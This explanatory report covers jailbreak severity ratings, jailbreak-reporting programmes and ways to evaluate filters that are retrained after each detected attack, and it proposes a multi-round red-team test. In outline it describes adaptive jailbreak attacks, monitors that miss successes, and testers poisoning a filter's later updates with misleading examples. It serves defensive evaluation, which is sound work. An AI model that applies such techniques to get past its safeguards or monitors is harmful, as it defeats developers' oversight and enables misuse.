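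As more models with weak safeguards reach the public, the baseline rises and each jailbreak of a well-guarded model adds less to what attackers can already do. Its rating falls, even though attackers as a group can do more harm than before. So although the rating gives a developer a fair idea of how urgently to correct a particular jailbreak, it is a poor guide to how much danger the public faces.

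### When to patch and when to stop access

A developer needs more than a severity rating to decide whether to withdraw a model. Software security has faced the same problem, and Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* discusses lessons from CVSS and two later schemes, EPSS and SSVC. EPSS estimates the chance that attackers will soon use a flaw. With SSVC, users answer a series of questions to decide how urgently to act. Developers could use a jailbreak rating to make decisions in a similar way.

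If capability gain is zero or low, the developer can leave the model running while patching it, because an attacker can get the same help elsewhere. If the gain is high but the technique is narrow and known only to a trusted researcher, the developer could restrict requests on the affected subject, or send them to a weaker model, until a correction is ready. If the gain is high and the technique is public, easy to use and effective on many tasks, the developer should stop access at once. Even a quick patch may come too late, because an AI agent can complete a long attack within a day.

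When harm and inconvenience to users both build up at a steady daily rate, the developer should withdraw the model if the daily harm exceeds the daily inconvenience, however long the correction takes. Withdrawing it for ten days inconveniences users ten times as much as withdrawing it for one, but it also prevents ten times as much harm. The time needed for a correction matters more when an attacker needs many sessions to do serious damage.

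Under these rules, the Amazon jailbreak required only a patch if Anthropic's account was right, but an immediate shutdown if the officials' account was. Ninety minutes was too little time to find out which was right. Anthropic could have gained time by sending all code-repair requests to Opus 4.8 while both sides ran the test on harder flaws. Programmers would have had a weaker assistant for a few days, but everyone else could have kept using Fable 5.

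A rating also needs regular revision, because a secret technique can suddenly become public. Moussouris publicly described the Amazon method within days of the shutdown, and the press repeated it. This did little harm while Fable 5 was offline. If the model had still been running without the new filter, the score for ease of discovery would have risen to its maximum.

Anthropic has committed to part of such a procedure. For the most severe jailbreaks, such as one that attackers are using to devastate power grids or banks, it promises to begin temporary countermeasures as soon as it confirms the severity. It is also creating a team to watch its main channels for jailbreak reports around the clock. The announcement gives no severity level at which Anthropic would withdraw a model.

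### Reporting channels

None of this helps if a report does not reach someone who can act on it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave complain that most developers have no official channel for reporting jailbreaks, that existing programmes impose broad secrecy agreements, and that developers grade the reports themselves. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) exclude jailbreaks from their programmes for reporting security flaws. Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI in October 2025 about a universal jailbreak that had produced step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply.

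Google argues that correcting such faults takes long-term work across several disciplines, and prefers that users report bad answers inside its products. Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried reporting this way and found that they could flag a single answer but not describe a technique. They also dispute Google's argument about long-term work, because some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks after a few examples.

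OpenAI and Anthropic have programmes for jailbreaks related to chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. Participants need the company's approval and must sign a secrecy agreement. Anthropic's agreement covers even jailbreaks it has already fixed. If a jailbreak works on several companies' models, the person who found it may not be free to warn the others. Anthropic's newer channel for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 pays nothing but is much more open. Anyone can report without a secrecy agreement, tell other affected developers, and publish after agreeing the timing with Anthropic. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reason that weapons jailbreaks are at least as dangerous as cyber ones, so they attribute the difference to outside pressure after the shutdown.

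Developers have some reason to keep the details of weapons jailbreaks private, because publishing them before a fix could help an attacker. They also have less respectable reasons to avoid reports. A severe finding embarrasses a company that has advertised its safeguards, and a written record of a known fault might help someone sue it.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose an independent clearinghouse modelled on the CERT Coordination Center, which has handled reports of software flaws since 1988. It would check who was reporting, grade each jailbreak by a common standard, and notify every affected developer and the relevant government bodies at the same time. Researchers would keep the details private for a limited period while the developers worked on a fix. In the Fable 5 case, such a body could have given Anthropic and the White House the same assessment of the Amazon paper before the order.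 The clearinghouse would also publish how long each developer takes to correct the jailbreaks it learns about, so outsiders could compare companies on more than one episode.

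## How to evaluate a defence that changes after each attack

A test of a fixed filter can end after one set of attacks. If the developer retrains the filter after each detected jailbreak, testers also have to attack the retrained version, because only a new attack shows whether the correction worked. Most of the published evidence for rapid response comes from tests that stop before that attack.

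### Why RapidResponseBench does not settle the matter

Peng and colleagues used the unseen variants in their benchmark to represent attackers who change their methods, but they chose every variant in advance. A real attacker who found that the new filter caught coded requests might try a long conversation, rather than a different code as in the benchmark.

In two of the six strategies, a language model adapts the attack by rewriting the request or steering the conversation until the target answers. The researchers ran these attacks while building the test set, so the attacks adapted to the original system and never to the updated filter. Giving the defences more examples shows how quickly they learn, but attackers don't get to adapt again afterwards.

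The benchmark also treats every successful jailbreak as detected, so a developer whose monitor catches one in ten would score as well as one whose monitor catches them all.

The 240-fold reduction therefore measures how much a filter can learn from one example, but not how well it would stop an attacker who keeps trying.

### Newer tests of defences that update

Some research from 2026 lets the attacker respond after the defence changes. *DARWIN* (2026) describes attack software and a filter that develop together. In each round, the software adds new strategies to its collection and generates attacks on the current filter, which then trains on them. Because the filter receives the attacks directly, the defender still doesn't have to detect them.

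*Self-Evolving Defense* (2026) tested two fixed defences against two adaptive jailbreak programs. One of the defences was a later version of the filter that Peng and colleagues retrained. The programs defeated both, and the paper proposes a defence that keeps learning.

A third project, *Defense-as-Skill* (2026), improved a guard for AI agents and then ran the original attack program against the finished version with the same budget. The guard cut the success rate of attacks on privacy from 43.3% to 8.3%. For attacks on what the paper calls specification integrity, the rate fell only from 53.3% to 43.3%. An average over all six kinds of attack would have hidden that difference.

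The most discouraging result comes from *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?* (2026), in which AI agents took turns attacking and repairing programs. The defender changed the code in 117 rounds, and the attacker won 115 of them. In one round, a test confirmed that the repair had stopped the original attack, but the attacker read the repair and later succeeded. An evaluation that ended with that test would have counted the repair as a success. The comparison with jailbreaks is loose, because users of a commercial chatbot usually cannot read its new filter. The rounds also came from continuing sessions, so the figures don't mean that each repair has a 2% chance of holding.

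No published test of a jailbreak filter appears to combine an attacker who responds to every update with a defender who learns only from what its own monitors catch. Brown and colleagues came closer to such a test when six people attacked successive versions of their cross-account monitor, but they were improving the monitor's design, not measuring how well a filter recovers after each detected jailbreak.

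### A test in rounds

Such a test could work as follows.

1. The developer tells the testers how its filters and monitors work and how it turns a detected jailbreak into an update.
2. The testers attack the system for a fixed period, with their attempts mixed into harmless traffic.
3. The developer's staff see only what their normal monitoring catches. A referee keeps the full record of successes and does not show it to them.
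4. The developer updates the filter using whatever it caught.
5. The testers attack the updated system, and the cycle repeats.

The third step separates this test from most existing ones. If the monitor misses a tester's best jailbreak, the update won't cover it, and the tester can use it again in the next round. Sharing the full record would hide this weakness. Because the testers know how the updates work, they can also send misleading examples in one round to weaken the filter they will face in the next.

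Testers improve with practice, so if they break the updated filter as quickly as the original, the update may have been useless, or it may have made the task harder while they got better at it. A second team that attacks only the original filter over the same period would help to distinguish between these explanations.

### What to fix before the first round

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum et al., 2025) describes how a hypothetical developer could test its defences against a beginner with less than $30,000 to spend. Many of its rules would also suit a test run in rounds.

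The testers' budget should cover attempts, working hours and money. It has to stay the same in every round, or a drop in successful attacks might only mean that the testers did less. Clymer and colleagues would let testers use anything the attacker could, including other AI models and jailbreaks sold on black markets.

Account bans need a separate rule, because testers who keep losing their accounts spend less time looking for jailbreaks. Clymer and colleagues suggest telling testers when the system would have banned them and adding a time penalty instead. A different team measures how long it takes to get past the identity checks and open a new account. If that takes four hours, each ban adds four hours to the tester's total. Experts adjust the figure for illegal methods, such as buying stolen identities, that the team can't use.

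Access means what the testers know and what the system shows them. Testers should know at least as much about the safeguards as a real attacker could learn. The developer also has to decide whether to tell them when the filter has blocked them and whether to show them its scores. Showing scores makes the test stricter but less realistic.

The time between rounds should match how long the developer really takes to update the defence. If updates normally take three days, the testers should have three days with the old filter after the first detection. But a tester with a list of forbidden questions may get through all of them in an afternoon, while a beginner working on a weapon might be able to use only a few answers a day. Clymer and colleagues therefore have the developer update every 24 hours or after a set number of successful requests, three in their example, whichever comes first. This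 rule is reasonable for the slow attacker they have in mind, but it would make a defence look stronger than it is against an AI agent that can use hundreds of answers in a day.

The rule for deciding whether an attack succeeded needs the most care. It should specify which requests count, how complete an answer has to be and who judges it. Automated judges make mistakes. Timm and colleagues at FAR.AI compared theirs with people's verdicts on 600 answers and found that it missed 23.6% of real jailbreaks overall and a third of the biology ones. It wrongly counted only 2.3% of harmless answers as successes. In a test run in rounds, missing a successful attack would make the defence seem to have held for longer than it did, so people should check a sample of the attacks judged to have failed.

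The testers also need a reason to try hard. Clymer and colleagues propose paying contractors a wage plus a bonus for breaking the safeguards, and barring them from owning shares in the developer.

### What to measure

| Measure | Definition |
|---|---|
| Effort to first success | Attempts, hours or money a tester spends before the first jailbreak works |
| Harmful outputs before correction | Forbidden answers that testers obtain before an effective update is in place |
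| Detection delay | Time from the first success to the first one the developer notices |
| Share never detected | Successes in the referee's record that the developer never finds, divided by all successes |
| Effort to regain success | Attempts, hours or money a tester spends after an update before a jailbreak works again |
| Harmless requests refused | False positive rate on ordinary requests and on specialist ones, such as questions from biologists |

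Some testers will run out of time without succeeding. Leaving them out of the average would make a strong defence look weak, because only the fastest testers would remain. Evaluators should instead report how many testers succeeded within 10, 50 and 100 attempts and how many never did. They should list the fastest tester's result separately, since one fast attacker may be enough to cause a catastrophe.

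The last measure prevents a developer from scoring well by blocking everything. The developer could also keep the refusal rate constant by adjusting the filter's threshold in every round, as Peng and colleagues did after retraining.

### An invented example with three rounds

Ten testers each make 100 attempts a week. At the end of each week, the developer updates its filter using what it has detected.

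| Measure | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful attempts out of 1,000 | 240 | 60 | 15 |
| Testers who succeeded at least once | 9 | 4 | 1 |
| Attempts the fastest tester needed | 18 | 15 | 17 |
| Hours from first success to first detection | 3 | 8 | 30 |
| Successes never detected | 24 (10%) | 18 (30%) | 12 (80%) |
| Harmless requests refused | 0.05% | 0.07% | 0.10% |

The average success rate falls from 24% to 1.5%. If the forbidden answers are scam letters, the defence is working well, because the testers obtained 15 in the last week instead of 240.

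The updates had little effect on the fastest tester, who needed 18 attempts to succeed in round 1, 15 in round 2 and 17 in round 3. For a harm that a single answer can cause, the defence was no better in round 3 than in round 1. The updates stopped the testers who were varying known techniques, but one person found a new technique every week. A developer that published only the average would misrepresent the risk.

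The monitoring got worse even though the number of undetected successes fell by half, because their share of all successes rose from 10% to 80%. The developer therefore has only three examples to learn from after round 3. If the fastest tester's technique is not among them, it will probably still work in round 4. The filter also now blocks twice as many harmless requests.

Suppose a second team attacked the original filter throughout, and its fastest member needed only one attempt in rounds 2 and 3 because the old jailbreak still worked. Each update then adds about 15 attempts, or most of a working day, to the best attacker's work. If the updates were making each new attack harder, as Vassilev hopes, the fastest tester against the updated filter would need more attempts each round, but the number does not rise in this example.

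Three figures from one team could easily be due to luck. The developer should repeat the whole sequence with several teams that don't share what they learn, and compare the results. A fourth and fifth round would show whether the pattern lasts, but would not replace the extra teams, because each round depends on what the same people learned in earlier rounds.

### What a run of failures proves

Suppose testers make 3,000 attempts and all of them fail. If each attempt independently had the same chance p of success, the probability of this result would be (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰, which equals 5% when p is about 0.1%. The 95% upper limit on the success rate is therefore about 0.1%, because at any higher rate the chance of 3,000 straight failures would be below 5%. Dividing three by the number of attempts gives almost the same limit, which is why statisticians call this the rule of three.

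Public tests are often too small to show that a model gives harmful answers only very rarely. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) calculates that if a model gives no harmful answers to 520 prompts, the upper limit on its rate of harmful answers is 0.57%, or about one in 174. The largest of the eight test sets it reviews has 2,100 prompts, which lowers the limit to 0.14%. On a set of 313 prompts, a model that gives a harmful answer once in 1,000 attempts would get a perfect score 73% of the time.

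The calculation also assumes that the judge detects every success. If the judge misses 23.6% of them, as FAR.AI's did, the upper limit after 3,000 apparent failures rises from 0.10% to about 0.13%.

Repeated attempts with the same technique can provide much less evidence than the same number of independent attempts. Suppose ten testers each try a different technique 300 times, and each technique either always works or never does. If all 3,000 attempts fail, the testers have ruled out only ten techniques. The 95% upper confidence limit on the share of such techniques that work is then about 26% (0.74¹⁰ ≈ 0.05).

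Zeros reported by AI developers often can't be used in the formula. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) found that one developer's figure came from repeated runs of a single task. Another developer's figure counted tasks, and the model had 30 attempts at each one. Some zeros were reported without the number of trials.

Even a sound upper limit of 0.1% on the chance of a successful attack applies to one attempt, and a persistent attacker makes many. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) points out that a record with no successful attacks limits the risk from a whole campaign only if the tester also has a model of how far each failed attempt sets the attacker back. An attacker who has to start again after every failure is much less dangerous than one who can carry on from the same point. A developer could avoid the need for this model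 by counting each tester's entire campaign as one trial, but about 60 independent testers would all have to fail before the developer could put the upper limit at 5%.

If testers make 1,000 failed attempts on each of three versions of a filter, the upper limit on the newest version's attack success rate is 0.3% at 95% confidence. Pooling all 3,000 attempts would lower the limit to 0.1%, but the earlier attempts count only if the updates could not have opened new gaps, and retraining a filter can open them.

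Finally, the limit covers only the kinds of attack the testers tried. Good–Turing estimation can help judge how much they missed. It divides the number of kinds of failure seen exactly once by the number of trials. If six techniques each succeeded once in 3,000 attempts, the chance that the next attempt succeeds with a technique that has not worked before is about 6/3,000, or 0.2%. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) compares this estimate with stricter upper limits, using random samples from 4,961 recorded sessions. All these methods depend on random sampling, so they cannot estimate how often an adaptive attacker will succeed with techniques outside the population the testers sampled.

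### What FAR.AI's leaderboard measures

Much current testing still relies on fixed attacks. MLCommons' *jailbreak v0.5 whitepaper*, for instance, describes a benchmark that applies publicly known jailbreaks and measures how far a system's safety score drops. FAR.AI's leaderboard uses fixed attacks too, but also estimates what an attacker would have to spend.

To save money, the researchers first test each combination of techniques on eight harmful requests in a subject area. If it works on at least half, they test it on 24 others. If it passes again, they test it on the full set of 72 to decide whether it counts as universal. The results are from July 2026.

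| Model | Universal jailbreaks in 1,000 random combinations | In 500 chosen by an expert | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | More than $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | More than $14,200 |

On Grok 4.5, 77% of the expert's combinations were universal jailbreaks, compared with 6% of the random ones, so finding one would take the expert fewer than two tries on average and someone choosing at random about 16. The published prices are for random search, so a skilled attacker would pay less.

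The figures also depend on how one defines cost. The $58 is the total spent on random search divided by the number of jailbreaks found. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* gives $24 for cyberattacks alone, which makes them Grok's weakest area. The technical report also estimates the cost for an attacker who stops after finding one jailbreak, correcting for near-duplicates. By that method, a cyberattack jailbreak costs $206, the most of the four areas where random search found any. The order of the models stays the same, so the leaderboard is more reliable for comparing models than for estimating the cost of a jailbreak.

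The figure of more than $14,200 comes from the rule of three. If none of 1,000 random combinations works, up to about three in every 1,000 might still work, and at that rate an attacker would try about 333 on average before finding one. This is the cost of a random search through FAR.AI's own collection of techniques, and somebody with a new idea might spend less.

An updated model may also improve in one area but not in others. The expert's combinations included ten universal biology jailbreaks of Grok 4.3 and none of Grok 4.5. In the other four areas, they included about as many universal jailbreaks of Grok 4.5 as of Grok 4.3, or more. Developers should therefore repeat the whole test after an update, not just the part covering the area they were trying to fix.

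In a test run in rounds, FAR.AI's method could provide a quick first estimate of the effort needed for the first successful jailbreak. It does not measure detection or what happens after a patch.

### From attack effort to estimated risk

AISI's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* recommends starting with the decision the evidence has to support, such as whether a model is safe enough to release. A developer cannot make that decision just from knowing that a jailbreak takes 50 hours. Under these principles, the developer first states what its safeguards must prevent and which attackers it has in mind. It then lists the safeguards, including "maintenance safeguards" that keep the others effective over time. Rapid response would be one of these. Next it collects evidence, with outsiders either doing the tests or checking the results, and plans regular reassessments. Finally, it decides whether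 the evidence and the plan are sufficient.

A developer still has to decide how much resistance to attack is enough. AISI's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* presents the work of Clymer and colleagues, some of whom work at AISI, as one way to set that threshold. They organise the evidence as a safety case. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), following Britain's Ministry of Defence, defines a safety case as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment.

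Clymer and colleagues begin by recording how many forbidden requests each tester gets answered as the hours pass. They use these curves to estimate how much the safeguards would slow a real attacker. Suppose an attacker without safeguards to contend with makes Q requests a day. After r requests, r/Q days have passed, and the attacker has some chance p of being able to cause the harm. If evading the safeguards for r requests takes a further E(r) days, the attacker reaches the same chance only after r/Q + E(r) days:

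p_with safeguards(r/Q + E(r)) = p_without safeguards(r/Q)

The risk then depends on how many attackers are willing to work that long. In an invented example, ten people a year attempt an attack that takes 100 answers from the model, and those who get all 100 have a 10% chance of succeeding. Without safeguards, getting 100 answers takes 20 days at five requests a day, and 30% of attackers would persist that long, which gives 10 × 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.3 successful attacks a year. If the safeguards add 60 days, and only 2% of attackers would continue for 80 days, the figure falls to 0.02, or one successful attack every 50 years. The developer multiplies this rate by the expected damage per successful attack and subtracts the risk that would exist if it had never released the model.

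The method can also estimate how long a correction can safely take. In one simulation, Clymer and colleagues assumed that a universal jailbreak suddenly made the safeguards useless. The estimated risk crossed the acceptable limit three months later, because attackers still needed time to complete their projects. If the developer had promised to correct the fault or restrict access within one month, the risk would have stayed within the limit. Clymer and colleagues chose one month arbitrarily, and the three months depend on invented inputs, but a developer could do the same calculation with measured inputs. A test in rounds would measure two of these inputs, the extra time an attacker needs after each update and the delay before the developer notices a new jailbreak.

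Clymer and colleagues call this a toy model with highly uncertain parameters. It assumes that the harm takes at least two weeks of work and that attackers are beginners who act independently. They acknowledge that the argument is hard to make when a few requests are enough to cause serious harm, and they leave fast attacks to future work. A network takeover that an AI agent can complete in 15 hours would be one of those attacks.

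### Objections to testing in rounds

Repeated tests by skilled people are expensive. The invented example would take 1,200 hours if each tester worked 40 hours a week. At $150 an hour, that would cost $180,000, not counting the referee and extra teams. But Anthropic's testers spent 1,736 hours on one version of its filters, so a large developer could afford several rounds by dividing up the hours it already pays for. FAR.AI's cheap first screening would also reduce the cost.

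Clymer and colleagues suggest another way to save money when testers rarely break a defence. When one tester finds a jailbreak, the developer makes several variations of it and gives them to different testers, who then attack the defence as it is updated. The developer learns more about its corrections without paying each tester to find a jailbreak from scratch. A developer that can't afford even this should say which defences it did not test properly. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) does this, reporting that its budget did not cover an adaptive attack on one defence.

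Publishing a working attack could help criminals, but leaving it out makes the result harder to check. FAR.AI removed operational details from its public report and gave the full version to the companies concerned. Government bodies, AI safety institutes, other leading developers and established security researchers can request it. A report on a multi-round test could likewise publish the rules, the budget and all six measures while keeping the jailbreaks private. Readers would still have to trust the people who saw the full record, so the referee should not depend on the developer for funding.

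The shortage of skilled testers is harder to solve. One experienced person designed all 500 of FAR.AI's expert combinations. Automated attackers can add many attempts, but the result depends on which attacker the developer uses, so the developer should name it. Better pay and legal protection would attract more people. AI Frontiers notes that testing for harmful answers breaks developers' usage rules, and that the protections that cover other security researchers may not apply. Developers could give testers written permission at almost no cost.

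The last objection is that every update makes the previous results out of date. This is true of attackers' success rate against a particular filter, which a developer should publish with the filter's version and date. A test in rounds also measures the process that produces the updates, which changes less often. If the effort attackers need to succeed again has risen over five updates, the developer has some reason to expect a similar result from the sixth. That reason becomes much weaker when the developer changes its monitors, training method or underlying model, and it should then run the full test again. After routine updates, a small team could spend a day trying to get past the defence again, and the developer could repeat the full test early if the team succeeds much faster than before.
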